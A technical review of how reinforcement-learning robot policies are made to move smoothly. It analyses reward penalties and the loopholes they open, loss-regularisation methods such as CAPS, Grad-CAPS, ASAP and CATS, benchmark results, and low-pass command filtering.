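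A narrower kernel would also make standing still less rewarding. Replacing 0.25 with 0.04 cuts a motionless robot's reward at a command of 0.3 m/s from 0.70 to 0.11. But at a command of 1 m/s, the motionless robot would earn about a hundred-billionth of the maximum, and its first slow steps would hardly change that. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* addresses this trade-off for a four-legged robot that has to bring its arm to a target up to 2.5 m away. The reward uses a wide kernel far from the target and narrower ones as the error shrinks.

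*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) drops the velocity-tracking reward. Its four-legged robot has six seconds to reach a target, and the task reward depends only on the robot's distance from the target during the last second. The policy can choose the path, gait and speed, so it can incur smaller penalties for joint acceleration, torque and abrupt actions without losing task reward, as long as the robot arrives in time.

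In simulation, this policy climbed stairs with 0.40 m steps and crossed 1.2 m gaps, each in at least 95% of trials. With the same penalties and weights, a velocity-tracking policy reached that success rate with 0.22 m steps and 0.15 m gaps. The penalties may explain little of the difference, because a velocity-tracking robot also loses reward whenever it changes speed to jump.

Standing still can also be the best policy when the task reward comes at the end. The task reward is proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance to the target in metres. A robot that never moves receives half the maximum when the target is 1 m away, and 4% when it is 5 m away. Staying put is the better policy if the total penalty for walking to the target exceeds the extra reward for getting there.

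### Counting smoothness only on success

*SmoothVLA* removes the payment for inactivity altogether. Its reward for a complete attempt is

R = success × (1 − 0.2 × mean jerk)

where success is 1 or 0 and the mean is the average magnitude of the tool's jerk over the attempt. A robot arm that does nothing earns 0. One that completes the task with a mean jerk of 0.4 earns 0.92. A grid search, which tries a set of candidate values, led to the weight of 0.2.

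With GRPO, the training algorithm, task success usually outweighs the penalty. GRPO runs several attempts at the same instruction, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four attempts succeed, with rewards of 0.928 and 0.912, and two fail, the normalised scores are about 1.02, 0.98, −1 and −1, so nearly all the training signal favours success.

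If all four succeed, with rewards of 0.928, 0.924, 0.916 and 0.912, the scores become 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and they differ only because of smoothness. The weight of 0.2 then has no effect on the scores, because it scales both the differences in reward and the standard deviation they are divided by.

When the mean jerk exceeds 5, the bracket in the formula turns negative and failure gets a higher reward than success. A completed task with a mean jerk of 6 scores −0.2, while dropping the object scores 0.

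Mean jerk in the paper's simulated tests is about 0.4 m/s³, so in those units an attempt would need more than twelve times the usual jerk to cross the threshold. However, the formula's jerk also includes the tool's rotation, and the threshold depends on the units. In centimetres, the same motion has a jerk value 100 times larger, so nearly every success would score below a failure. Replacing the bracket with exp(−0.2 × mean jerk) would avoid this, because the exponential is always positive. At a mean jerk of 0.4 it gives 0.923, almost the same reward as before.

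In simulation on the LIBERO set of manipulation tasks, *SmoothVLA* reports jerk 13.8% lower than standard reinforcement learning and 4.5% lower than learning from demonstrations. Applying these percentages to the paper's averages for the two baselines gives slightly different values for SmoothVLA's jerk, 0.347 and 0.357 m/s³, so the comparisons may come from different runs.

The smoothness term did not reduce task success. On the spatial tasks, average success across five test conditions was 54.1% with the term and 48.2% with a reward for success alone. The paper reports no spread for these figures, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to chance.

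It is also unclear whether the arm moved more steadily or just more slowly. If a robot follows the same path with the same motion slowed uniformly to take k times as long, its jerk falls by a factor of k³. Taking 5% longer would therefore be enough to reduce jerk by 13.8%, and the reward doesn't penalize taking longer. Comparing the durations of the attempts would show which happened.

### Ending the episode early

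An episode usually ends when the robot falls, and the policy receives no further reward. If the total future reward would be negative, the policy gets a higher return by falling. Suppose each step of walking gives a reward of 0.7 and penalties of 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forever has a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10, and falling immediately has a return of 0.

NVIDIA calls such a policy "suicidal" and says the symptom is a sudden drop in episode length. Its page offers rules of thumb and no experiment, but treats the failure as familiar.

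The risk is greatest early in training, when exploration noise inflates the penalty. For a robot with 12 joints, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces an expected squared action change of 24 per step. An action-rate weight of 0.1 makes the penalty 2.4, more than double the largest tracking reward in the example above. The policy may learn to fall before it learns to walk, even if a fully learned gait would earn a positive reward. This is one reason to increase the penalty weight gradually.

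The simplest fix is to add a penalty P for ending the episode. The policy still gains by falling if its average net loss per step exceeds P(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With P = 10 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1 per step. Increasing the smoothness weight can push the loss past this limit, so P may have to rise as well. NVIDIA warns that the termination penalty needs tuning for each task and that the right value shifts during training.

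The preferred method here is value bootstrapping, in which the training program replaces the usual zero at the end of an episode with the critic's estimate of the future return, so that ending the episode brings neither gain nor loss. This depends on a good critic, because an error in that estimate affects the calculated return of earlier steps. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen and colleagues use bootstrapping when the robot runs out of time, leaves the training terrain or exceeds a joint speed of 50 rad/s, but they count hitting the ground with the torso as a failure.

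A different solution is to have no negative rewards at all. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* adopts this rule because it enforces its limits through random terminations, much as Panchal and colleagues do for their humanoid. When a violation carries a termination probability δ, the program multiplies that step's reward by 1 − δ. If the reward consists of a task term r⁺ and a penalty λψ, the policy receives

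(1 − δ)(r⁺ − λψ)

The paper argues that violating a constraint therefore reduces the penalty. This reduction comes at the worst moment, because the violent motions that break a torque or velocity limit also consume a lot of power and involve abrupt actions. At a hard limit, where δ = 1, the penalty disappears.

A violation does not always benefit the policy, because the factor reduces the task reward in the same proportion as the penalty. With a penalty of 0.8 and δ = 0.25, a violation lowers the step's total from 0.20 to 0.15 if the task reward is 1.0, but raises it from −0.30 to −0.225 if the task reward is 0.5. The policy can benefit from a violation when the affected rewards, including those expected later, add up to less than zero. The same condition makes falling on purpose beneficial. If every reward is zero or positive, neither exploit can benefit the policy.

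This is why the lunar robot has an exponential smoothness reward instead of a penalty, and its power and stability terms are also positive and bounded. The planned experiments covered tracking precision, terrain and soil, and the removal of constraints. None of them isolates the effect of positive rewards, so the argument for using such rewards is based on the algebra.

Positive rewards do not by themselves prevent a robot from standing still. A smoothness reward of 0.2·exp(−|Δa|/σ), where Δa is the change in action, equals a constant 0.2 minus a penalty of 0.2·(1 − exp(−|Δa|/σ)). In episodes of fixed length, the constant adds the same total to every policy's reward, so it does not affect how policies rank, and a motionless robot still receives the full 0.2 at each step.

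The bound does help, because a squared penalty has no upper limit. With the bound, the robot loses at most 0.2 per step, however jerkily it walks, which is less than the 0.30 it gains by walking at 0.3 m/s.

Positive rewards can also create the opposite incentive, to prolong the episode. If completing the task ends the episode, a robot that earns 0.2 per step for smoothness may put off completion. With a discount factor of 0.99, the smoothness reward for never finishing adds up to 20, more than a completion bonus of 10. This is less of a risk in the lunar task, because the target stays fixed throughout the episode and the robot earns its task reward at every step for being close to it.

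### Postponing the movement

Discounting reduces the weight of later penalties. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 steps later counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, of its size. If the task reward arrives at a fixed time, the policy gets a higher return by moving as late as it can.

Suppose a walk takes 100 steps and incurs a penalty of 0.01 at each. The discounted total penalty is 0.63 if the robot starts at once and 0.14 if it starts 150 steps later. The reward for arriving is the same in both cases, so waiting increases the return by 0.49.

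Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot that received its task reward only at the end of the episode, while the penalties were larger when it walked. The policy therefore learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target. The researchers wanted the robot either to use all the available time or to arrive early and wait at the target.

A squared penalty normally favours spreading a movement out, but discounting distorts this too. Suppose the robot has to cover a fixed distance, and the penalty at step t is the square of the distance v[t] covered in that step. The discounted total is lowest when moving a little further costs the same at every step, so γᵗv[t] has to be constant:

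v[t] = v[0] / γᵗ

Without discounting (γ = 1), the best speed is constant. At γ = 0.99, it rises by about 1% per step, so it is 2.7 times as high after 100 steps and 12 times as high after 250. At 50 actions a second, 250 steps take 5 seconds, which is how long Rudin and colleagues' experiment runs before the task reward begins. Over those steps, speeding up this way raises the undiscounted penalty by 48% compared with walking at a constant speed. The undiscounted penalty better represents the strain on a real machine.

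Their remedy was a stalling penalty of −1, before weighting, for every step at which the robot moves slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 m from the target. This offsets what the robot gains by waiting far from the target. The comparisons of terrain difficulty and energy consumption test the whole method against other task rewards, so they do not isolate the contribution of this penalty.

The penalty depends on the robot's speed, not its progress toward the target. A robot moving at 0.11 m/s avoids it but covers only 0.55 m in 5 seconds, and some targets are 5 m away. Pacing back and forth would also avoid it. These loopholes follow from the formula, but Rudin and colleagues do not describe a policy using them.

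When the task reward covered too short a period, the policy also learned to jump or lean towards the target just before the episode ended. The simulation reset before the robot could crash, as a physical robot would have. Giving the reward over a full second made the policy stop at the target in a stable position.

A discount factor closer to 1 would also reduce the incentive to wait. At 0.999, the best speed in the example rises by only 28% over 250 steps. But the critic then has to predict rewards much further ahead, and Rudin and colleagues note that their algorithm needs a factor below 1 to be stable.

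### Satisfying the measure only

A policy may stand still, fall early or wait because the penalties are badly weighted, even though the program measures them correctly. A penalty can also fail to measure the motion it is supposed to control.

Consider a joint with a stiffness of 100 N·m/rad, weak damping and a moment of inertia of 0.05 kg·m². After a disturbance it oscillates at

f = (1/2π) · √(100/0.05) ≈ 7.1 Hz

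If the target angle jumps once by 0.01 rad, the joint swings around the new target with an initial amplitude of almost 0.01 rad. The peak jerk of that swing is close to 900 rad/s³, more than twice the highest joint jerk limit cited for the KUKA arm. Before weighting, the action-rate penalty is 0.0001 at the step when the target changes and zero afterwards.

A policy could damp a vibrating joint by moving the target against the oscillation, but each correction would add to the penalty. A penalty on commands alone can therefore discourage the policy from damping the vibration. This is a prediction from mechanics, not a result observed in a trained policy.

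According to NVIDIA, a policy can look smooth in simulation because high simulated friction or damping absorbs its aggressive, noisy commands, but the physical robot then cannot run it. A penalty on joint motion alone would not catch this. NVIDIA recommends penalising changes in the action directly and inspecting the joint commands in a second simulator before deploying the policy on the robot.

Penalties on both commands and joints can still be incomplete. Rudin and colleagues already penalised joint acceleration, torque, collisions and abrupt actions, but they added a separate penalty on foot acceleration to soften impacts with the ground, which are loud and can damage the motors and structure.

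A jerk penalty can miss a single jolt, depending on how the program averages the jerk. For example, one 100-step motion might have a jerk of 2 throughout, while another has a jerk of 1 for 99 steps and 100 for the remaining step. The second motion has a lower mean jerk, 1.99 against 2, but a much higher mean squared jerk, about 101 against 4.

The reward in *SmoothVLA* averages the unsquared magnitude of jerk, so it would score the motion with the jolt slightly higher. Idle time also lowers the average. Suppose an arm completes a task in 100 steps with a mean jerk of 0.4, then learns to add 100 motionless steps. The mean falls to 0.2 and the reward rises from 0.92 to 0.96, although every jolt remains. The paper reports average jerk, which would not show either effect.

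In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen and colleagues give peaks more weight by continuing the penalty for a hard landing over several steps. They add up the foot acceleration above 30 m/s² and let the sum decay with a time constant of 0.06 s. At 50 actions a second, about 72% of the sum carries over to the next step, so the total penalty for a single hard impact is roughly 3.5 times its one-step penalty. They want the policy to slow each foot before it lands.

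### Can a penalty increase oscillation?

According to Ahn and colleagues, earlier work found that reward penalties increased oscillation when the task reward was sparse. This finding matters because many manipulation tasks give a reward only on completion, but the experimental evidence for it is limited.

In *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a penalty on changing actions in simulated driving, where the policy chose from a short list of actions such as changing lane, accelerating and braking. They subtracted 0.05 from the reward whenever the action differed from the previous one, and then evaluated the trained policies without this penalty. They did this with two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC, and with their own method. They measured oscillation as the proportion of steps at which the action changed.

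The penalty reduced oscillation for all three algorithms in a driving task called Two-Way. In Intersection, a driving task with a sparse reward, the paper describes the penalty's effect as counterproductive. Its conjecture is that the penalty disturbs the original reward structure, and training settles on a poor policy that small changes don't improve. The experiment does not isolate sparsity, because the two tasks also differ in other ways. It also has no counterpart to jerk, because the actions are discrete and every switch counts the same.

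Ahn and colleagues also cite *LipsNet*, by Song and colleagues. Its abstract describes a comparison between their network and an ordinary one but no test of a reward penalty, so it adds no evidence about sparse rewards.

There is a theoretical reason to suspect a training problem. Let J be a policy's expected return without the penalty and P its expected total penalty before weighting. Suppose policy A is the best possible at weight w₁, and policy B the best at a larger weight w₂. Then

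J_A − w₁P_A ≥ J_B − w₁P_B

J_B − w₂P_B ≥ J_A − w₂P_A

Adding the two lines gives (w₂ − w₁)(P_A − P_B) ≥ 0, so P_B cannot exceed P_A. If training always found the best policy, a larger weight could never increase the total penalty. A real increase would mean that training had not found the best policy, as Chen, Tang and colleagues suspect. Their conjecture is still incomplete, because the most obvious poor policy under such a penalty is to repeat one action forever, which would reduce oscillation.

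Another possible explanation is the way oscillation is measured. The penalty depends on the total number of switches, while the oscillation ratio divides that number by the length of the episode. A 40-step episode with 12 switches has a penalty of 0.60 and a ratio of 0.30, but a 10-step episode with 5 switches has a lower penalty, 0.25, and a higher ratio, 0.50. A policy that learned to finish or crash sooner could therefore lower its penalty and appear more erratic. Knowing the episode lengths would help test this explanation for Intersection.

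Sparse rewards and smoothness terms can work together. *SmoothVLA* gives a reward only at the end of an attempt, and jerk still fell. It starts from a policy that has already learned the tasks from demonstrations, so some attempts succeed from the beginning. Rudin and colleagues trained from scratch with a reward concentrated in the last second, but they initially also rewarded any movement towards the target. They removed this extra reward once the task reward reached half its maximum. Training was still unstable enough that a different random seed could make a run fail.

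## Can a policy be made smooth without changing the reward?

Loss regularisation leaves the reward as it is and adds a smoothness term to the training loss, the number that training reduces by adjusting the network's weights:

L = L_RL + λ · L_smooth

L_RL is the algorithm's usual policy loss, which falls as the expected return rises, and λ sets the strength of the smoothness term. The critic still estimates only the task return, but the policy is trained on both terms, so making it smoother can still reduce task performance.

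### How a loss term differs from a reward term

A policy with a single weight k might set the action to a = k·s, where s is the state. If k is 5 and the state changes by 0.1 between two steps, the action changes by 0.5 and the squared change is 0.25. The slope of this squared change with respect to k is 2k · 0.1², or 0.1. Because the slope is positive, a smaller k gives smoother actions, so training lowers k without first having to try a different action.

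A reward penalty, by contrast, affects training only through the returns of the actions that the algorithm happens to try, where it is mixed with the task reward and the randomness of exploration. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins point out that designers tend to keep the penalty small to protect the task reward, and that its effect can then disappear on hard tasks. Mysore and colleagues also distrust the critic because its estimate of the return can be inaccurate.

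The loss term avoids two other difficulties with reward penalties. It usually compares the network's outputs before exploration noise is added, so the noise does not inflate the loss early in training. The program can also compute both outputs from recorded states, so the policy does not need its past actions as inputs.

A loss term covers less than a reward penalty can. It applies only to the policy's commands, because a loss on joint jerk or foot impact would require differentiating through the simulator. It also treats the recorded states as fixed. If one gait needs abrupt commands at every stride and another does not, a reward penalty credits an early action that leads to the gentler gait, while a loss term only makes the policy's commands vary less in the states that the current gait visits.

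### Smooth over time and smooth across states

A policy has temporal smoothness if it chooses similar actions at successive states, and spatial smoothness if it chooses similar actions at any two states that lie close together. The policy's Jacobian J, the matrix of sensitivities of actions to inputs, connects the two. The rate of change of the action a is the sum of J · ds/dt, from the robot's own movement, and J · dε/dt, from sensor noise. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and J can stretch a vector by at most a factor ‖J‖, its norm. Ahn and colleagues therefore obtain the bound

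‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J · ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ · ‖dε/dt‖

Temporal smoothness keeps the first term small, because it means low sensitivity in the direction in which the robot's state is moving. Spatial smoothness keeps ‖J‖ small, which means low sensitivity in every direction. It could do both jobs, since ‖J · ds/dt‖ is at most ‖J‖ · ‖ds/dt‖:

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J‖ · (‖ds/dt‖ + ‖dε/dt‖)

The second bound can be far looser than the first. Suppose a policy has one output and two inputs, with sensitivities of 0.5 and 20, so ‖J‖ is about 20. The state moves at 1 unit per second along the first input only, and the noise changes at 0.1 units per second. The first bound is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and the second is 22. Lowering the second bound requires a weaker response to the second input. If that input is the robot's tilt, the robot may need the strong response to stay upright.

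### CAPS

CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the model for most later methods. It adds one loss term for each kind of smoothness:

L_T = ‖π(s[t]) − π(s[t+1])‖

L_S = ‖π(s[t]) − π(s̄[t])‖

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and s̄[t] is s[t] with random noise added. The designer sets the size of this noise to match the expected measurement error and gives each term its own weight.

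Mysore and colleagues tried CAPS with four learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, training 11 policies for each combination. Average smoothness scores improved in all 16 combinations. Average reward rose in seven, including all four on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and fell in the other nine.

They also trained drone policies with each term alone. The table gives smoothness scores in thousandths (lower is smoother) and the average tracking error in real flight.

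| Loss terms | Score in simulation | Score in flight | Error in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal only | 0.056 | 1.10 | 7.8°/s |
| Spatial only | 0.021 | 0.37 | 14.9°/s |
| Both | 0.021 | 0.16 | 9.3°/s |

Mysore and colleagues expected the spatial term to help policies transfer from simulation to a real drone. In flight, it gave a lower score than the temporal term, but tracking was much worse. Its score was also 18 times as high in flight as in simulation, nearly as bad as the temporal term's factor of 20. With both terms the factor was about 8, so the results support combining them more strongly than using the spatial term alone.

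Neuroflight, the earlier neural controller that drew so much current in these flights, relied on a heavily engineered reward for smoothness. It already scored 3.23 in simulation, 11 times as high as a conventional controller, so the move to a real drone explains little of its roughness. All ten CAPS policies, trained with a much simpler reward, were fit to fly, but only a handful of Neuroflight's were. This is evidence against Neuroflight's reward design, but it does not show how a well-tuned action-rate penalty would have done.

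### Grad-CAPS and ASAP

CAPS penalizes any change of action, including a steady one that the task requires. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, call the result over-smoothing. Their method, Grad-CAPS, drops the spatial term and penalizes the difference between successive action changes, ‖Δa[t] − Δa[t+1]‖, where Δa[t] = a[t] − a[t−1]. This is the length of the second difference, applied in the loss rather than the reward. The penalty is zero for a steady rise and large for a zigzag.

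The raw difference between consecutive steps depends on the size of the actions. Steps of +15 and −10 differ by 25, and steps of +3 and −2 differ by 5, although both are zigzags of much the same shape. Dividing by the net displacement (5 in the first case and 1 in the second) gives 5 for both. A steady rise of +15 and then +10 gives only 5/25, or 0.2.

Lee and colleagues' final formula replaces the division with multiplication by tanh(1/|δ|), where δ is the net displacement, so that the loss does not explode when δ is close to zero. If a single action runs from −1 to 1, however, |δ| cannot exceed 2, so this factor always lies between 0.46 and 1. The independence from scale is then mostly lost. For example, a zigzag of +0.3 and −0.2 has a loss of 0.5, and one a tenth as large has a loss of 0.05.

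In a test where the policy had to follow a cosine wave, plain SAC (a standard algorithm) had an average reward of −16.6, CAPS −20.7 and Grad-CAPS −14.2. The CAPS policy changed its action least, but it flattened the wave. The results with SAC on two simulated robots were:

| Method | Half-Cheetah reward | Half-Cheetah action change | Humanoid reward | Humanoid action change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
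| Plain SAC | 13,060 | 6.76 | 7,530 | 1.13 |
| CAPS | 10,126 | 4.11 | 7,076 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAPS | 13,092 | 6.08 | 8,014 | 0.75 |

On Humanoid, Grad-CAPS was nearly as smooth as CAPS and earned more reward. On Half-Cheetah, it kept the reward but reduced the average action change by only 10%, against 39% for CAPS. Grad-CAPS does not target this first difference, so it may have removed more zigzags than the 10% reflects. Both methods used a weight of 1, and Lee and colleagues found in the wave test that CAPS tracks better at lower weights, though with more zigzags.

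Another objection to CAPS is that adding random noise to each input can produce a state the robot never reaches, such as one where a joint angle does not fit the reported position of the hand. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, instead count two states as similar if both could follow from the same previous state. Their method, ASAP, adds a second network output that predicts the policy's current action from the previous state. Because several states could have come next, the prediction tends towards the average of the actions the policy would choose in them. The spatial loss pulls the actual action towards that average, and ASAP uses a version of the Grad-CAPS term for temporal smoothness.

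On six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3% with PPO and 27.9% with SAC. Kwak and Hwang tested the terms separately on two of the tasks, and the temporal term produced most of the gain. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, plain PPO scored 1.709, PPO with only the temporal term scored 0.241, and the full method scored 0.179. On Walker, a two-legged robot, the scores were 1.764, 0.541 and 0.345.

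They also tested ASAP in more realistic robot simulations, with sensor noise and varied physics. With ASAP, an arm reaching for a target ended 0.62 cm away on average instead of 0.90 cm, and its smoothness score was 31% lower. When the arm had to lift a cube, the score fell by 60% and the average return hardly changed, but the spread of returns across seeds doubled. Kwak and Hwang suspect that the smoothing restricted exploration, so that some runs never learned the task properly.

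### Penalising the Jacobian directly

If the noise in the CAPS spatial term is small, with standard deviation σ, and the program squares the difference in actions, the term averages about σ²‖J‖²_F. The quantity ‖J‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the sensitivities in J. Xie, Karol and Hodgins skip the sampling and add this sum to the loss:

L = L_PPO + w · ‖J‖²_F

With an ordinary network, calculating J made each training iteration about 1.5 times as slow, and learning took almost twice as many iterations. They therefore designed a Linear Policy Net, for policies that imitate a recorded movement. The network reads only the reference movement and produces a matrix K and a vector k, and the action is

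a = K·s + k + â

where â is the reference joint angle. The Jacobian with respect to the state is then simply K, which the network has already calculated. This version learned fastest of all the methods they tested.

The experiments compared the loss term with action-rate penalties in the reward, at weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A simulated humanoid with 28 joints learned to walk, do a backflip and perform a table tennis footwork drill. Each cell gives the percentage of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz, followed by the joints' average jerk relative to their peak speed, both averaged over three seeds.

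| Method | Walking | Backflip | Footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothness term | 8.8; 134 | 26.6; 169 | 27.1; 178 |
| Reward penalty, 0.01 | 9.2; 134 | 11.8; 133 | 13.6; 144 |
| Reward penalty, 0.1 | 5.5; 134 | 2.8; 111 | 2.0; 118 |
| Reward penalty, 1 | 1.5; 107 | not learned | 0.5; 95 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1; 109 | 4.0; 110 | 5.6; 125 |
| Jacobian penalty, Linear Policy Net | 0.9; 116 | 8.7; 141 | 1.3; 117 |

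The strongest reward penalty, which failed on the backflip, gave the smoothest footwork by a wide margin and the lowest jerk in walking. A reward penalty with a weight of 0.1 worked well on the backflip and the footwork but left jerk in walking unchanged. The best reward penalty for each movement matched or beat the Jacobian penalty on most measures, but the best weight differed between movements. The Jacobian penalty reduced jerk in all three movements with the same weight, w = 10, so its advantage here was that it needed less tuning.

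The comparison includes the Lipschitz-constrained policy, a variant of the Jacobian penalty that takes less compute. It penalises ‖Jᵀ(a − ā)‖², where a − ā is the exploration noise in the action. On walking and the backflip, it did no better than having no smoothness term. The weight may be the reason. With the exploration variance of 0.01 used here, this expression averages 0.01·‖J‖²_F, so at the same weight of 10 it would be a hundred times weaker than the full Jacobian penalty.

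The backflip also shows a limitation of the Jacobian penalty. A policy with low sensitivity to the state can still change its action quickly when the state changes quickly, and K, k and â can all change during the movement. Xie, Karol and Hodgins acknowledge that their penalty does not reliably reduce the change in actions over time.

### What did the 2024 benchmark find?

Christmann and colleagues compared seven smoothing methods with plain PPO on eight simulated tasks, training every policy with nine random seeds. Two of the methods, CAPS and L2C2, added terms to the loss. L2C2 scales its artificial states to the distance between successive real ones, and can smooth the critic as well as the policy. Three methods changed the network. LipsNet, for instance, divides the output by the size of its gradient and multiplies the result by a learned limit on steepness. The other two combined LipsNet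 with either CAPS or L2C2.

The paper recommends LipsNet with L2C2, and its abstract credits this hybrid with 26.8% smoother control and a worst-case performance loss of just 2.8%. The full results are less reassuring:

| Task | Return, plain PPO | Return, LipsNet + L2C2 | Fall in smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −944 | −870 | 17% |
| Ant | 833 | 1,684 | 55% |
| Reacher | −6.05 | −6.27 | 44% |
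| LunarLander | 170 | −281 | 85% |
| Shadow Hand | 5,025 | 4,913 | 14% |
| Motion imitation | 697 | 678 | 24% |
| Velocity tracking | 5.98 | 5.83 | 35% |
| Handstand | 3.37 | 3.45 | 28% |

On LunarLander the hybrid failed completely, and LipsNet with CAPS scored even lower, at −304. Christmann and colleagues left LunarLander and Ant out of both headline figures because the results varied a lot between methods. But the LunarLander result wasn't due to a few unlucky seeds, because the gap of 451 points is more than six times the larger of the two standard deviations. The 2.8% figure is also slightly wrong for the remaining tasks. The 26.8% average can be reproduced only by including Reacher, where the return was 3.6% worse, although that difference is well within the spread between seeds.

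Christmann and colleagues suggest that the LunarLander policies got stuck optimising smoothness too early in training. Loss regularisation can thus produce a policy that moves smoothly but fails the task, as an excessive reward penalty can. In their benchmark, CAPS alone scored −117, against 170 for plain PPO. The failure is not inherent in the method, and evidently depends on details of the implementation. With the same algorithm and task, CAPS scored 141 against plain PPO's 169 in tests by Mysore and colleagues, 187 against 173 in those by Kwak and Hwang, and 206 against 221 in those by Ahn and colleagues.

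The tests on a physical four-legged robot covered the last three tasks, in runs of six seconds. Training with varied physics and sensor noise made the plain policy smoother, and the differences between methods shrank. Every method was smoother than plain PPO on velocity tracking, but several were rougher on motion imitation and the handstand. L2C2 and its hybrid with LipsNet did well overall. When someone lifted the robot or turned it over, plain policies tended to produce bursts of fast oscillation, while the recommended hybrid kept the robot still until it was upright on the ground again.

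### Is temporal smoothness enough?

CATS, the newest of these methods, keeps only the temporal term and increases its weight steadily during training. After k of K training steps, the loss is

L = L_RL + (k/K) · λ · L_T

where L_T is the average squared difference between the policy's outputs at successive states. Ahn and colleagues designed the ramp so that the policy could learn the task before having to do it smoothly, which addresses the early sticking that Christmann and colleagues suspected.

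Dropping the spatial term seems risky, because the temporal term only limits sensitivity in the directions the robot has moved. The argument for dropping it starts from two states, u and v, that can both lead to the same next state s′. The temporal term pulls the action at u towards the action at s′, and does the same for the action at v, so the two actions also approach each other. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, and the variance is never more than the average squared distance from any fixed point, such as the action at s′. Averaging over all next states gives

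L_S ≤ 2 · L_T

where L_S is now the average squared difference between the actions at two states that share a next state. If actions at successive states typically differ by 0.1, actions at such a pair typically differ by at most 0.14.

The inequality covers only states that share a next state. To test the hypothesis that most nearby states do, Ahn and colleagues added noise to the policies' inputs. CATS policies were about as insensitive to the noise as policies from several methods with a spatial term, except with SAC on LunarLander.

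CATS was tested with PPO and SAC on five simulated tasks, with ten runs for each combination. It lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by 63.2% on average, ranging from 7% for PPO on LunarLander to 91% for PPO on Ant. The average return did not fall on Ant, Hopper or Walker. On one benchmark task, CATS added 19.8% to the training time, while the other five methods added between 28.6% and 83.5%.

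The ramp mattered most for SAC on Ant. The return was 2,572 with the full weight from the start, 3,656 without smoothing and 4,251 with the ramp. The policy trained at full weight was smoother, with a score of 0.290 against 0.557. In five of six combinations of task and algorithm, the ramp gave a higher return than either of two fixed weights.

The comparison with other methods gives CATS an advantage, because Ahn and colleagues tuned it for these tasks but ran CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP with settings from the ASAP study. In a fairer, separate test, they varied the weights of a temporal-only and a spatial-only version of CAPS and compared the returns of equally smooth policies on Hopper and Walker. The returns differed little with moderate smoothing, but the temporal version kept much more of the return with strong smoothing.

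The evidence from physical robots is mixed. On Mysore and colleagues' drone, the temporal term alone gave much rougher control than both terms together, though the temporal-only version had no ramp. Ahn and colleagues ran two smoothed policies, CATS and CAPS, on the Franka arm. CATS stayed within 10 cm of the target in 72.2% of 36 trials, and CAPS in 50.0%. CAPS had the better smoothness score in these trials, 0.081 against 0.105, so smoother commands do not explain the advantage of CATS. In ten trials each of placing a cube on a table, CAPS succeeded six times, CATS five and plain PPO four.

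The difference between 72.2% and 50.0% is about twice its standard error, but this error reflects only the variation between targets. Ahn and colleagues tested one policy per method on the arm, the one with the best success rate in simulation, and a different training run might have reversed the order. They also left reward penalties out of these trials to isolate the effect of each loss term, so the trials do not show whether CATS would beat a well-chosen action-rate penalty or improve results when combined with one.

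### Why none of these methods sets a limit

A loss term is averaged over the states visited during training, so, like a limit on the average cost, it allows rare large jumps. It also has no direct influence on the policy's actions in states unlike any in the training data.

A network with a guaranteed maximum steepness comes closer to limiting the action's rate of change, but it only limits how much the action changes for a given change in the inputs. The inputs can jump, for example when a foot hits the ground, a sensor fails or an operator sets a new target. If a policy takes the target's coordinates as inputs and its action can change by up to 2 for every metre the target moves, moving the target by half a metre can change the action by up to 1 in a single step.

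In recordings from the Franka arm, the CATS policy responded to each new target with smaller changes than plain PPO and settled quickly, but its training set no upper limit on those changes. To run plain PPO safely, Ahn and colleagues scaled the position commands and used a low-level controller that yields to contact forces. They did the same for CAPS and CATS.

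## What does filtering the commands do, and what does it cost?

A low-pass filter sits between the policy and the robot's low-level controller and smooths every command. Unlike a reward penalty or a loss term, it works the same way in states that the policy never encountered in training. It also delays the commands, because a sudden change in the action may be jitter or the start of a deliberate movement, and the two can be distinguished only from the actions that follow.

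### How a first-order filter works

The simplest low-pass filter mixes each new action with the previous filtered command:

y[t] = β · y[t−1] + (1 − β) · a[t]

Here a is the policy's action, y is the command the robot receives, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the filter. With β = 0.8, each command is 80% of the previous command plus 20% of the new action. If the action jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the first five commands are 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. Each command closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the fourteenth is the first to exceed 0.95.

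After n steps the remaining gap is βⁿ. The time constant τ is the time in which the gap shrinks to 37% (1/e) of its size. At 50 commands a second it is

τ = −Δt / ln β = 0.02 / 0.223 ≈ 0.09 s

The cutoff frequency is about 1/(2πτ), or 1.8 Hz. An oscillation at that frequency keeps 71% of its amplitude, and faster ones keep less.

To find the delay, take an action that rises steadily, a[t] = t. The filtered command ends up rising at the same rate but L steps behind, so y[t] = t − L. Putting this into the filter equation gives

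t − L = β(t − 1 − L) + (1 − β)t

and therefore L = β/(1 − β). With β = 0.8 that is four steps, or 80 ms. Faster oscillations lose more amplitude but arrive with less delay:

| Frequency | Amplitude that remains | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 87% | 72 ms |
| 2 Hz | 67% | 58 ms |
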